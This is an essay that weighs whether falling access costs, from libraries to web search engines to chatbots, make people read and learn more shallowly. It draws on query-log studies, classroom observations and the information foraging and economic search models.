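# Cheap access to information, shallow search and shallow learning: from early search engines to conversational AI

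## The claim and the steps it rests on

The easier information is to get, the less care people may take with it. On this view, someone who can reach thousands of documents from a desk will look into more of them than a library visitor would, but will read each one less closely and learn less. Librarians and education researchers first made this argument about web search engines, which return a ranked list of links and leave the reading to the user. The argument has returned with conversational AI. These chatbots are built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text), and they compose an answer instead of listing links.

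Suppose someone wants to know who the first woman in space was and how old she was when she flew. The answer is Valentina Tereshkova, who was 26. In a library without internet access, the reader tries the catalogue or asks a reference librarian, walks to the shelf, finds the passage, and may need a second book for her date of birth. In 1999, the reader could type a few words into a search engine such as AltaVista or the new Google, open two or three links, and read until they found the name and age. A chatbot user can type the question and read the answer in one sentence.

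Two experiments give a rough idea of how long searches take. *A Day without a Search Engine* (Chen, Jeon and Kim, 2010) turned a random sample of real search-engine queries into 305 questions. One group looked for answers in a University of Michigan library without using the web, and another looked online. Where both groups found an answer, the library search took 22 minutes on average and the web search took 7. The queries date from May 2009, and a searcher in 1999, with a slower connection and a smaller web, probably needed longer. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023) tested the astronaut question on 95 people. About half used a Google-like tool, and the rest used a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The search group took 2.42 minutes and the chatbot group took 0.34, or about twenty seconds. The astronaut question is easier than most of the library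 questions, so the 22 minutes and the twenty seconds can't be compared directly, but in each experiment the newer tool was faster.

Web search, the faster method, did better on some measures and worse on others. In *A day without a search engine*, the journal version of the library study, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013) reported that web searchers answered 66% of factual questions correctly and library searchers 43%. Raters found the library's sources more trustworthy and the web's more relevant. For a second set of questions, which people had sent to an online reference service, the raters preferred the library's sources overall.

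### Access cost and the work it pays for

The access cost of information falls as people move from the library to the chatbot. Morgan, Patrick and colleagues, in *Improving memory after interruption*, define this cost as the time, physical effort and mental effort needed to get information. It includes both walking to the shelf and thinking up a better search term.

The effort of answering a question goes into three kinds of work: locating sources, judging and reading them, and combining them into an answer. A source here is any page, article or document that a searcher can open and read. These kinds of work are easier to tell apart in a school essay than in the astronaut question, which one sentence in one source can answer. *The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary 14-year-old, Louise, whose homework is to explain how thunderstorms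 and lightning form. She types "lighting" and "thunderstorms", and the engine corrects her spelling. The first video is storm footage with dramatic music, so she drops it and adds the word "friction", which she half remembers from a children's television programme. She then watches two explanatory videos and takes notes, skips one text page, opens another because the site's name sounds familiar, and decides that she has enough, though she still has to write the essay.

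The search engine did nearly all of the locating for Louise. It helped a little with the judging, since a ranking is already a guess about which pages are worth opening, but she had to find out for herself that the first video was useless, and the engine did not combine the videos and the web page for her. Search engines now do somewhat more (Google has shown instant answers to some queries since 2012), but they still mainly reduce the work of locating. A chatbot reduces the work of locating, judging and combining. Louise could ask it how lightning forms and get an explanation that already draws on many sources, and it could write the essay for her too. An AI answer is a text of this kind, which a model composes from many sources, whether it appears in a chatbot or above a list of search results.

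Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside tool to do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) found signs of it in the diaries of people who spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google. Google users described choosing information by the credibility of its source in 43 of their 140 entries, while ChatGPT users did so in none of their 98. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating such counts as measurements, and diaries leave out whatever their writers did not think worth recording. Still, the ChatGPT users had much less opportunity to choose among sources, because the choosing had largely happened before they saw any text.

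A system that takes over work may do it badly. In a fact-checking task that Xu and colleagues set, the chatbot often failed to correct mistakes in the user's prompt. Someone who wants to check an AI answer has to open sources, which brings back part of the effort that the chatbot removed. Chatbots also don't reduce every kind of mental effort. Some of the ChatGPT users whom Mittal and colleagues studied were frustrated by the work of steering the conversation towards what they wanted to know.

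### What a search cost before the web

The definition of access cost leaves out money, but searching was expensive before the web. Dialog, a service that grew out of the aerospace company Lockheed, sold searches of databases in many fields. It often charged more than the equivalent of $50 an hour, according to Weber (2020) in *The Bourne Collection*, a history for the Computer History Museum, and most people without a corporate budget could not afford it. Roberts (1981), in *Online Information Retrieval, Promise and Problems*, introduced such services to hobbyists who read the computer magazine *Byte*. In a note some forty years later, he recalled paying a dollar or more a minute.

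University readers usually reached these databases through a librarian. Ankeny (1989), in *Mediated searching on end-user systems*, reports that at Ohio State University's main library, where staff mostly used the full-price services, a search cost an average of $15.45 per database and $22.04 per reader between 1986 and 1988. Knowledge Index, Dialog's cut-price evening service, charged $24 an hour. In Ankeny's comparison, a simple search for fifty records on Dialog cost $30.93 and needed only 51 seconds of connection, because the company printed the results offline. The same search on Knowledge Index cost $4.72 but occupied the librarian for almost twelve minutes while the records printed. These prices gave searchers good reason to plan a query before connecting.

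Time was the larger burden for the reader. *Who Is Going to Mine Digital Library Resources?* (Rudner, 2000) describes how a literature search used to take its author weeks. He made an appointment with a reference librarian, who knew the database and was trained to search it, and explained what he needed. A few days later he received 30 to 100 citations. He marked the promising ones, and sometimes the librarian ran a second search based on those. Then he spent hours in the library finding the articles, followed up their references, and went back for more.

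So readers relied on others for much of their searching long before search engines existed. But the librarian gave Rudner a list of citations, and he still had to read the articles and combine what they said himself.

### Early statements of the worry

Rudner thought that readers searched poorly once they began to do it for themselves. Over two days in November 1998, he tracked 3,420 people who searched ERIC, a database of education research, on the web. More than half said they were preparing a research report. On average they examined fewer than four records, and the median user spent just under six minutes searching. Expert searchers used about six times as many alternative terms as these users did. Rudner concluded that "ready access to resources can lead to decreased research quality".

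His logs alone are not enough to support that conclusion. He had no comparable record of how similar readers behaved when librarians ran the searches, and no measure of what anyone went on to learn or write. A user who looked at four records in six minutes may have been careless, come back the next day, or needed only one reference to finish a paragraph.

The worry is much older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. The king objected that people who relied on writing would stop exercising their memory, and would seem to know a great deal while knowing little. Both objections have modern versions. Psychologists have reported that people tend to remember less of what they expect to be able to look up, which is called the Google effect, and some have found that people overrate their own knowledge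 after searching online. The earlier complaint about writing is not evidence for or against the one about search engines.

### Four meanings of "superficial"

A critic who calls a search superficial may mean any of four things, and a change in technology could make searches more superficial in one sense and less so in another.

Depth of search is how much a searcher examines within one source or one list of results, for example whether they read a paragraph or the whole article, or check the top three links or the top thirty. Breadth of search is how many different sources or queries the searcher tries. In the Michigan experiment, Chen and colleagues found slightly more breadth on the web, where searchers opened 3.9 links per question, than in the library, where they looked at 3.1 sources. The average time per source, under two minutes on the web and about seven in the library, is a poor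 measure of how closely anybody read, because much of the library time went on catalogues, stairs and shelves.

Selectivity is the extent to which a searcher chooses high-value sources over low-value ones, and indiscriminate search is search with low selectivity. It can vary independently of depth and breadth. A doctor who skims twenty abstracts and then opens the one good review article has searched broadly and very selectively, though she has read most of what she saw very thinly. A pupil who reads all of the top result, whatever it is, has searched narrowly and indiscriminately but with some depth. Rudner suspected that his users had low selectivity because they were content with anything relevant, but his logs counted records, queries and minutes, which don't show whether a user picked the good records.

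The remaining sense, depth of learning, concerns the result. It is how far a learner can explain, apply and evaluate what she has learned, beyond recalling it. Researchers usually grade it with a revised version of a scale devised by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues. Its levels, in ascending order, are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. *Towards searching as a learning process* (Rieh, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, 2016) groups these levels into three modes. Receptive learning covers remembering and understanding, as when Louise can reproduce the explanation of lightning that a video gave her. Critical learning covers applying, analysing and evaluating, as when she compares two videos that disagree and works out which is wrong. In creative learning, she would use what she knows to produce a new idea or design.

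These modes do not rank tasks by difficulty. Memorising the bones of the hand, a receptive task, may be harder than spotting the flaw in a bad advertisement, a critical one. More important for the claim, Rieh and colleagues think that even intense practice in one mode does not build ability in another. They also argue that search engines help people acquire facts but do much less to help them analyse or synthesise. If they are right, a test of recall could completely miss a loss in those skills.

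The nutrition study by Mittal and colleagues used a wider test. It measured receptive learning with multiple-choice questions about key concepts. For critical learning, participants interpreted a nutrition label and judged two meal plans, and for creative learning they drew up their own three-day plan. Scoring such answers takes more judgement than marking a fact right or wrong. Rieh and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to grade learners' written summaries for facts, interpretation and critique had problems because the length of a summary and the writer's prior knowledge affected the scores.

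### The argument in steps

With these terms the claim becomes an argument in four steps:

1. Lower access cost makes people read each source less.
2. Lower access cost also makes them less selective.
3. People who search in this way learn less.
4. Conversational AI continues the same fall in access cost, so the effect should grow.

Biologists developed foraging theory to explain when an animal leaves one patch of food for the next, and it predicts shorter stays when the next patch is close. If sources are treated as patches, people should spend less time reading each source when the next is easy to reach. The theory less clearly implies that they will become less selective. A searcher who can reach another page in a second may open almost anything, since a bad choice wastes little time. But the same searcher can also leave a bad page quickly, and so might become choosier.

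Whether shallow searchers learn less depends largely on whether learning is measured per question or over a period of time. Participants in the Michigan experiment could have answered three questions on the web in the time one library search took. Someone who learns a little less from each question but asks three times as many may know more by the end of the afternoon, at least in the receptive sense. Chen and colleagues also found that library searchers got no answer to 10 to 13% of their questions, while web searchers found some answer to all of them. Even if skimmers do learn less, skimming may not be the cause, because weaker or less interested students may be more likely to skim and may learn little for other reasons.

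The extension to conversational AI assumes that a chatbot is a search engine that takes less time and effort to use. Chatbots do keep reducing the time it takes to get an answer. But web search made it easy to move between sources and left the reading to the user, which is why one might expect people to hop from page to page. A chatbot user may open no page at all. Chatbots could therefore reduce the breadth of search, which web search is supposed to have increased. Any loss of learning would then have to come from something other than hurried reading, most likely from users no longer judging and combining information themselves.

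## What people did with the first search engines

Much of the early evidence on the claim's first two steps comes from query logs, the records a search engine keeps of what people type into it. An entry usually contains the query, the time, and a code identifying the user. In the late 1990s some search companies opened their logs to researchers, who could measure what very large numbers of people did without asking them.

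### Short queries and one page of results

The largest of these logs came from AltaVista. In *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log*, Silverstein, Marais and colleagues analysed nearly a billion requests from 43 days in August and September 1998. They divided the requests into 285 million sessions, each meant to represent one person's attempt to find one thing. A session ended after five minutes without a query. The average query had 2.35 terms, a term being a word or a phrase in quotation marks. Users entered only one query in 77.6% of sessions, and they saw only the first screen of ten results for 85.2% of queries.

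In a typical AltaVista session, the user entered one query and looked at the results once. The average was higher, at 2.02 queries, because a few sessions were very long. About nine sessions in ten held one or two queries, so the few with more than three must have averaged about nineteen each. Silverstein and colleagues suspected that robots, programs that submit queries automatically, produced these long sessions. One session ran to 172,325 queries, and the second most common query, "applet", came almost entirely from a robot.

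In *Real life, real users, and real needs*, Jansen, Spink and Saracevic (2000) examined a smaller and slightly older log from Excite, a rival search engine. The log held 51,473 queries from one day in March 1997. In *Searching the Web*, Spink, Wolfram and colleagues then similarly analyzed just over a million Excite queries from a day that September.

| | Excite, March 1997 | Excite, September 1997 | AltaVista, August to September 1998 |
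|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Jansen and colleagues | Spink and colleagues | Silverstein and colleagues |
| Size of log | 18,113 users | 211,063 users | 285 million sessions |
| Average terms per query | 2.21 | 2.4 | 2.35 |
| Entered only one query | 67% of users | 48.4% of users | 77.6% of sessions |
| Saw only the first page of results | 58% of users | 28.6% of users | 85.2% of queries |

Query length is nearly the same in all three logs, but the share that stopped at the first page differs, and on Excite it halved between March and September. It seems unlikely that the public became so much more patient in six months. Spink and colleagues warn that each study counted in its own way, and they advise readers to compare the trends rather than the numbers. The AltaVista percentage is also based on queries, while the Excite percentages are based on users. Someone who entered three queries and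 turned to a second page for one of them would count in the Excite figures as a user who went past the first page, but would add two one-page queries to AltaVista's. Even with these differences, a large share of people, somewhere between a quarter and well over half, looked at ten links or fewer.

People also seem to have viewed fewer pages of results over time, according to *How are we searching the World Wide Web?* (Jansen and Spink, 2006), which compared nine logs from five American and European search engines. On Excite, the share of users who looked at only one page had risen back to 50.5% by 2001. This could be the growing carelessness that the claim predicts, but Jansen and Spink suggest that the engines got better at ranking. Better ranking would let people find the right link without looking as far down the list.

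The shares of one-query sessions and one-word queries, however, stayed about the same, as Hook (2006) points out in *Study of Search Engine Transaction Logs Shows Little Change*, a critical review of the nine-log comparison. Hook also notes that the data did not include Google, by then the most popular engine. Jansen, Spink and Pedersen (2005), in *A temporal comparison of AltaVista Web searching*, found that both queries and sessions on AltaVista grew longer between 1998 and 2002, although 70% of sessions still lasted five minutes or less. The logs therefore support the view that most searches were brief, but only weakly support the view that people put in less and less effort.

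### What the logs leave out

The AltaVista and Excite logs contain only requests to the search engine, so they show how far people went through a list of results but not what they did after clicking on a link. Someone who looked at one screen of results may have spent the next hour reading the first article. The logs therefore don't measure how closely people read a source, which is what the first step of the argument is about.

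Jansen and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Someone searches for a professor's home page. The top ten results don't include it, but they do include the university's home page, so the searcher goes there and browses until they find the professor's page. The log records only one query and one page of results, which makes the search look like it took little effort.

The five-minute rule for AltaVista sessions can also make a search look shallower when the user reads carefully. If someone enters a query, reads an article for ten minutes and comes back with a better query, the rule counts two sessions of one query each. If they had skimmed for only two minutes, both queries would have counted as one session. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that they missed queries that people revised after the cutoff. They also could not tell whether someone who stopped after one screen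 had found the answer, had given up "in despair", or didn't know that changing the query might help.

Another difficulty is that many queries were not attempts to learn anything. "Yahoo" and "hotmail" were both among AltaVista's 25 most common queries, and most people who typed them presumably wanted to get to those websites. Andrei Broder, a computer scientist at AltaVista, later called queries that aim to reach a site the user already has in mind "navigational". His 2002 paper, *A taxonomy of web search*, distinguished them from informational queries and from transactional ones, where the user wants to do something such as shop or download a file. In a sample of 400 AltaVista queries, he classed about 20% as navigational, 48% as informational and 30% as transactional.

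Navigational queries should end on the first page, but they are not common enough to explain why so many other queries ended there too. If Broder's proportions had held in 1998, and every navigational and transactional query had stopped at the first page, about 70% of the remaining AltaVista queries would still have stopped there. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples taken a few years apart, but it suggests that most people who wanted information were also content with ten links, or at least did not ask for more.

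As with Rudner's logs, we can't tell from these logs whether the same people would have searched more thoroughly before the web. The closest comparison is with older studies of commercial databases and similar systems, where the average search used between 7 and 15 terms, three to seven times as many as on Excite. But Jansen and colleagues concede that this comparison may mean little, because the people and the circumstances were so different. Many of the database searchers were experienced, and on services like Dialog somebody paid by the minute. A database that returns every matching record also requires a long, exact query, while two words are often enough for an engine that ranks its results.

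Lack of skill probably contributed too. Excite let people combine words with the operator AND if they typed it in capitals. Only about one user in twenty tried it, and half of those got it wrong, usually by forgetting the capitals. The true error rate is a little lower, since some people who typed "and" meant the ordinary word. A short query may therefore come from someone who would have searched better if they had known how.

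Some searches did not replace any earlier kind of research. "Spice girls" and "titanic" were also among AltaVista's top 25 searches, and hardly anyone who typed them in 1998 would otherwise have gone to a reference librarian. When searching became easy, people began to look up many things they would previously have left alone, and a lot of these were worth only a minute. This can make the average search shallower even if nobody takes less care over the questions that matter to them.

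### Students with homework to finish

School and university work is closer to what worried the librarians, because the student is supposed to learn something. *A visit to the information mall* (Fidel, Davies and colleagues, 1999) describes how eight students from a horticulture class at a Seattle high school searched the web for a homework assignment. The researchers watched the students think aloud over three class sessions, and interviewed them, their teacher and the school librarian. The students searched quickly and kept closely to the question. When a search failed, they changed it or went back to a page they knew and started again from there. They were satisfied with what they found, and impatient when a page was slow to load.

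This is a fair picture of what critics meant by superficial search. But in a librarian's review of the study, *In the Growing Information Mall, Some Things Never Change*, Fargo (2017) stresses that the students wanted to finish as fast as possible and that the assignment gave them little reason to explore. A student in that position would probably rush through an encyclopedia too. Fargo also observes that they were learning to use the web while doing their homework, and did neither well. Some of their apparent carelessness may have been inexperience, which would probably fade with practice. The study had only eight students and no comparison group, so it shows how hurried searching works much better than it shows what causes it.

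*Student Searching Behavior and the Web* (Griffiths and Brophy, 2005) reports that 45% of British university students went to Google first when they needed information, while 10% went first to their university library's catalogue. These figures cover only where students began, not how much they then read. A student who started with Google may have followed a link to a journal article and read all of it.

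The most influential report of these years came from CIBER, a research group at University College London. The British Library and JISC, a body that supports technology in British universities, had asked it to study the "Google generation", the young people who had grown up with search engines. Its report, published in January 2008, described users of online libraries as skimming from one title or abstract to the next. About 60% of people who used electronic journals looked at no more than three pages, and as many as 65% never came back. A typical visit to a journal site lasted eight minutes.

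CIBER found the same habits in professors as in undergraduates. This counts against the idea of a damaged generation, but it fits the claim about easier access fairly well, since access had become easier for professors too. The evidence again lacks a comparison with reading in print. A website records every page a visitor opens, whereas a scholar who read one article in a printed journal in 1985 left no record of the ones she skipped. An eight-minute visit is also long enough to choose an article and save it for later. CIBER's researchers saw that people downloaded many articles to keep, but could not tell how many of these anyone went on to read.

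The American technology writer Nicholas Carr brought the worry to a wide audience that summer with an essay in *The Atlantic*, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" He wrote that he could no longer concentrate on a long book as he once had, and he blamed his years on the web. He cited the CIBER report in support but admitted that anecdotes like his own did not prove much.

### Shoppers who visited one shop

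*On the Depth and Dynamics of Online Search Behavior* (2004), by Eric Johnson, Wendy Moe and colleagues, found that households compared few shops online. The study used records of the websites that more than 10,000 households visited. In a month when a household looked at any online bookshop, it visited 1.2 of them on average. The figures were 1.3 for shops that sold compact discs and 1.8 for travel sites. If easy access makes people flit from source to source, the effect should be strongest in online shopping, where another shop is a click away, a given book is the same everywhere, and comparing prices can save money.

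Everyone counted visited at least one shop, so an average of 1.2 means that roughly four in five or more visited only one. Such a narrow search may have been reasonable, since the saving on a paperback is small and a shopper who already trusts one site has some reason to stay with it. The study also has no figures for how many physical bookshops the same households had visited. Still, most of these shoppers stayed with one site even though switching took almost no effort, unlike the restless searchers the claim describes.

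Shopping is an imperfect stand-in for study, because a buyer can stop after finding the right book, but a student who has found one good article on a disputed question still has more to read. Still, the shoppers' behavior shows that easy access isn't enough to make people visit other sources. They also need to expect that the next source will be better, or at least different.

### An older preference for the nearest source

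People chose sources for convenience long before they could search for them easily. In 1968 Peter Gerstberger and Thomas Allen published a study of how engineers in research and development chose sources of technical information, including colleagues, outside experts and printed literature. The engineers rated each kind of source for accessibility and technical quality. Accessibility was a better predictor than quality of how often they used a source. Gerstberger and Allen concluded that the engineers were trying more to limit their effort than to get the best information available.

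These were trained professionals, working on problems that mattered to their employers, decades before the web. If they took the nearest source over the best one, then easy search can't be the only cause of low selectivity. Later interviews suggest the same. Lynn Connaway, Timothy Dickey and Marie Radford reported in 2011, from two large American studies of library users and non-users, that convenience affected people's choices at every stage of looking for information. One participant, quoted in the paper's title, said, "If it is too inconvenient I'm not going after it". The effect was most prominent among the young, but it held for all ages and for academics as well as students.

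The evidence from engineers does give the claim some support, though. It shows that ease of access strongly influences which sources people use, and the claim depends on this. It doesn't show whether people become more or less selective when information in general becomes easier to get. Convenience works against quality when a good source is a long walk away and a mediocre one is at the next desk, but not when both are one click away. To find out whether people actually become choosier, researchers would have to vary the effort of searching among otherwise similar people, which they can't do by studying logs.

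Two web pages were rarely equally convenient, because one ranked above the other in the results. Users who took the most convenient source chose from the first ten links, so the quality of their sources depended heavily on how well the engine ranked pages.

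## Why cheaper access predicts shorter reading

Theory gives a reason to expect people to read less of each source when the next one is easier to reach, although the search logs can't show whether they do. The reason applies to careful searchers as much as to lazy ones. If another good page is a few seconds away, five more minutes on this page may teach the reader less than the first five minutes on the next. Two formal models make this argument precise: one from biology about how long to stay with a source, and one from economics about how many results to examine before trying a new query.

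### When to leave a source

Pirolli and Card began information foraging theory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Their 1995 paper, *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, compared a person looking for information with an animal looking for food, and their 1999 paper, *Information foraging*, developed the comparison into a full theory. A bird that eats berries finds them in patches and divides its time between eating in one patch and flying to the next. A searcher's patch may be an article, a website or a list of results, and the searcher gains useful information instead of energy.

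In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published a rule for how long the bird should stay, now known as the marginal value theorem. It assumes that berries become harder to find the longer the bird stays in a patch. The bird should leave when the rate at which it is finding berries falls to its average rate over the whole trip, including flying time. Until then it is finding berries faster than average, and after that it would do better by moving on.

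For a searcher, let g(t) be the information gained from t seconds with a source, and let T be the number of seconds it takes to reach one. Each source then takes T + t seconds in all. The average yield is highest when

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

where the left side is the current yield and the right side is the average yield of the whole search.

Suppose that t seconds with a source yield √t units of information. The first minute then gives about 7.7 units and the second only 3.2 more. After t seconds, the rate of gain is 1/(2√t). The searcher should leave when this falls to √t/(T + t), the average rate once the time T taken to reach the source is included. Setting the two equal gives T + t = 2t, so t = T, and the searcher should spend as long with each source as it took to reach it.

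| Time to reach a source | Best time to spend on it | Units per source | Sources per hour | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 600 seconds | 24.5 | 3 | 73 |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 7.7 | 30 | 232 |
| 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 2.4 | 300 | 735 |

Reaching a source might take ten minutes at a library and six seconds online. When access becomes a hundred times faster, a searcher who gets the most possible per hour takes a tenth as much from each source but gets ten times as much per hour. Someone who kept reading each source for ten minutes would get only about 146 units per hour, a fifth of the maximum.

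Nobody learns much from a page in six seconds. The example exaggerates partly because it leaves out the time people need to get oriented in a new text. That time counts as access time, and a faster connection doesn't reduce it. If it takes 20 seconds, the best stay in the bottom row becomes 26 seconds.

The result also depends on how quickly a source's yield of information declines as the reader continues. If a text gives information at a steady rate until its last line, the reader should finish it, however near the next one is. Pirolli and Card found a constant yield in Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large collection into clusters of related documents. Users scrolled through the titles in a cluster to pick out the relevant ones, and the yield stayed constant because these were scattered at random. Pirolli and Card showed that if the program put the most relevant titles first, users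 would gain information faster and should leave each cluster sooner. This supports Jansen and Spink's suggestion that people looked at fewer pages of results because search engines had become better at ranking.

The theorem describes what would work best, and people may not behave that way. Pirolli and Card did not assume that searchers calculate anything or know everything about their surroundings. Animals don't calculate either, and Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reviewed how well such models predict their behavior. He and a colleague had found only 11 clear numerical matches in 125 studies, although most of those studies were not designed to test numbers. But the prediction that animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away held almost everywhere biologists had looked, and Stephens knew of only two exceptions. It is therefore reasonable to expect people to stay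 longer with a source when the next one is harder to reach, but not to expect their stays to match the lengths in the table. Experiments that vary how much effort searching takes can test this directly.

### Nielsen's prediction about Google

In June 2003 the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen applied the theorem to search engines in an article called "Information Foraging: Why Google Makes People Leave Your Site Faster". He argued that people had put up with mediocre sites because finding a better one took so long. Once Google made good sites easy to find, people had less reason to stay on any one site. He expected them to make short visits to many sites, which he called information snacking. Many site owners instead expected visitors to stay longer because Google was sending them to good sites.

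Looking back in 2026, Nielsen gives an example in *Information Foraging Theory* of a searcher, Alice, who gets ten facts from her first 30 seconds on a page, three from the next 30 and one from the 30 after that. If the next good page is two minutes away, she does best to stay for a minute. If it is ten seconds away, she should leave after 30 seconds. Her travel time falls to a twelfth, but her visit only halves. With the square-root curve, her visit would also fall to a twelfth.

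Google reduced the time it took to reach a good page and made good pages a larger share of the ones people opened. The larger share raises the average yield of the search while each page yields what it did before, so people should leave every page sooner, including the good ones. The prediction would be different if the pages themselves had all become richer. In *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) proved that if all patches are alike and all become richer by the same factor, the best stay does not change, because the current yield and the average rise by that same factor and still meet at the same moment.

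Nielsen's prediction therefore follows from the theorem, but it's less clear that it came true. In *Jakob on Google* (2003), a discussion on the site owners' forum WebmasterWorld, one contributor objected that Nielsen's article had no figures on how long visits lasted. Nielsen now writes that the theory proved right, but his account of the Google years doesn't include such figures either. Coding Horror's *Designing for Informavores* cites a later book of his, which found that people give up on a site within two minutes. Without a comparable figure from before Google, this doesn't show that visits got shorter.

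Another forum contributor had noticed that visitors from Google always spent less time on his site than other visitors did. He thought this was because they arrived directly at the page that had what they wanted. They may have skipped the home page and the menus but read that page as closely as anyone else, so a shorter visit is poor evidence of shallower reading.

A third contributor thought that people would come to trust Google's top result and look no further. He cited a report that on Teoma, a rival engine, the share of users who returned to the results after clicking on one fell from 40% to 19% within about a month. This is a second-hand figure about one engine, but it shows a limit of the theorem. The theorem describes a forager who always wants more, but a person with one question can stop when it is answered, so better ranking may lead them to read one source instead of many. The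 online shoppers who mostly visited a single bookshop behaved more like that person than like Nielsen's snackers.

### How many results to examine per query

Leif Azzopardi, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, modelled how searchers decide how far to go down the results of one query before typing another. He treated queries and documents as two inputs that can partly replace each other, much as an economist treats labour and machinery. A searcher can collect the same information by typing a few queries and examining many results for each, or by typing many queries and examining only a few results for each.

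*Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* (2022) restates the model and then extends it to systems that hold a conversation. In a simple version, a searcher who makes Q queries and examines A documents per query has

gain = k · Q^b · A^(1−b)

cost = aQ + QA

The number k reflects how productive the search is overall, and b reflects how much extra queries add compared with extra documents. If b is 0.55, doubling the number of queries raises the gain by 46%, and doubling the documents per query raises it by 37%. The model counts the effort of examining one document as one unit, and a is the number of units a query takes. If typing a query takes 20 seconds and examining a document takes 5, a is 4.

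The best A is the one that reaches a given gain at the lowest cost:

1. Holding the gain fixed, a searcher who examines 1% more documents per query can make (1−b)/b percent fewer queries.
2. The cost equals Q(a + A), and 1% more documents per query makes the part in brackets grow by A/(a + A) percent.
3. The cost is lowest where the saving and the extra expense are equal, so A/(a + A) = (1−b)/b.
4. Solving for A gives A = a(1−b)/(2b−1).

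The solution holds only if b is above 0.5. Below that, examining more documents always saves more effort than it takes, so the best plan is to make one query and keep going down the list. When b is 0.55, the formula becomes A = 4.5a. If a query takes as much effort as examining four documents, the searcher should examine 18 documents before trying another query. If it takes only as much effort as examining one, the best number falls to 4.5.

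This could explain some of the difference between database searches in the 1980s and early web searches, since a query took much more planning on Dialog than on Excite. However, the numbers depend heavily on b. At b = 0.6, the same drop in the effort of a query reduces the best number of documents to read from 8 to 2, and nobody can determine the right b from a log.

A more important limit is that the model's prediction depends only on how long a query takes relative to examining a document. If the time to type a query falls from 20 seconds to 5 and the time to examine a document falls from 5 seconds to 1.25, a is still 4 and the searcher should still examine 18 documents. If only examining documents becomes faster, the searcher should examine more of them per query. The model therefore doesn't predict that faster access in general makes people look at fewer results.

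The two models can even give different predictions about depth of search. A faster connection makes each result quicker to open. In the foraging model, this shortens the trip to the next source, so people should read less of each page. In Azzopardi's model, it reduces the time a document takes relative to a query, so people should go further down the list of results. A searcher might do both, opening more links and reading less of each page. Neither model was designed for a user who opens no links, and *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) argues that generative AI changes the time and effort that foraging theory assumes a search requires.

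### Less from each source, more in total

Both models predict shorter reading or shallower searching because it benefits the searcher. In the square-root example, the searcher reads each source for as long as it took to reach it, so reading takes up half of every hour both in the library and on the web. On the web, that half hour is spread over 300 sources instead of three, and it yields ten times as much information because the searcher reads only the richest part of each source.

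Azzopardi's model gives a smaller benefit. When a falls from 4 to 1 and the searcher spends the same total effort, he makes four times as many queries and examines the same number of documents overall, but gains about 15% more. A critic who looked only at documents per query would see a three-quarters drop and might conclude that the searcher had become careless.

People don't always keep searching for as long as before, though. Suppose a pupil needs 73 units of information to write a school essay. With sources ten minutes apart, this takes an hour, including 30 minutes of reading. With sources six seconds apart, it takes six minutes, including three minutes of reading. If she then stops, she has collected just as much information but spent far less time with the material. This case is probably common, since the Seattle students whom Fidel and colleagues watched wanted above all to finish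 their homework. Whether cheaper access leads people to collect more information in total depends on what they do with the time they save, which neither model predicts.

### Which sources are worth reading

The second step of the argument was that easier access makes people less selective. Foraging theory has a separate model of selectivity, the diet model, which predicts nearly the opposite. In this model, a predator meets several kinds of prey and has to decide which are worth catching. Pirolli and Card rank items by profitability, which is an item's value divided by the time it takes to handle. The forager should accept an item only if its profitability is at least as high as the average rate of value it could get from better items, including the time it takes to find them.

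Suppose a good article is worth 30 units and takes ten minutes to read, while a poor page is worth 4 units and takes four minutes. The article yields 3 units per minute of reading and the page yields 1. If good articles take half an hour to find, someone who reads only those gets 30 units every 40 minutes, or 0.75 per minute. A poor page yields more than that per minute, so she should read one when she comes across it. If good articles take two minutes to find, she gets 2.5 units per minute from them alone, and every poor page she reads lowers her average.

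The number of poor pages does not affect this decision. Pirolli and Card compare them to junk mail, which is no more worth reading when more of it arrives. So a web full of bad pages should not lower people's standards, as long as the good ones are easy to find.

The animal evidence partly supports this. More than three-quarters of the relevant studies that Stephens cites found that animals preferred the more profitable prey. But the model also predicts that animals will either always take a given kind of prey or never take it, and this prediction consistently failed because animals keep eating some of the less profitable prey. People would probably also keep reading some poor pages, even if they chose better ones more often.

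The model also assumes that the forager recognises each item on sight and loses no time by passing it over. On the web, people often have to judge a page from its title and a line or two of text, cues that Pirolli and Card call information scent. Louise, the imaginary pupil with the thunderstorm homework, opened a useless video before she could reject it. When a search engine makes sources quick to reach but doesn't make good ones easier to recognise, people may open more bad ones, even if they soon leave them.

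Choosing sources by profitability differs somewhat from how a librarian would want people to choose. Profitability is value per minute, so a long source can rank low even if it contains more than any other. Nielsen gives the example of an answer that takes 300 words on one page and is buried in a 3,000-word essay on another, where the short page is the better choice. The searcher also judges the value, so for a pupil who wants to finish quickly, the most valuable page may be the easiest to copy from.

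In *The rising entropy of English in the attention economy*, Pilgrim, Guo and Hills (2024) extended the diet model to publishers who compete for readers. In their model, as information becomes more abundant, people demand more of it per minute but also accept shorter items. They note that a single social media post isn't worth a trip to the library, but may be worth reading if it takes no time to reach. They also found that the vocabulary of American texts has become more varied since about 1900, which fits the idea that publishers now pack in more information. This is only indirect evidence about readers, since a varied vocabulary is not the same as valuable content, and other changes in writing could have made the vocabulary more varied.

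### Whether understanding adds up

Both models measure information in units that add up. In the Scatter/Gather studies, Pirolli and Card counted the relevant documents that a user collected. This suits a task such as building a reading list, where the tenth relevant document is about as useful as the first. It suits other kinds of learning less well, because someone who reads the opening lines of ten pages about lightning may read ten times that it is an electrical discharge without ever reaching an explanation of how the charge builds up.

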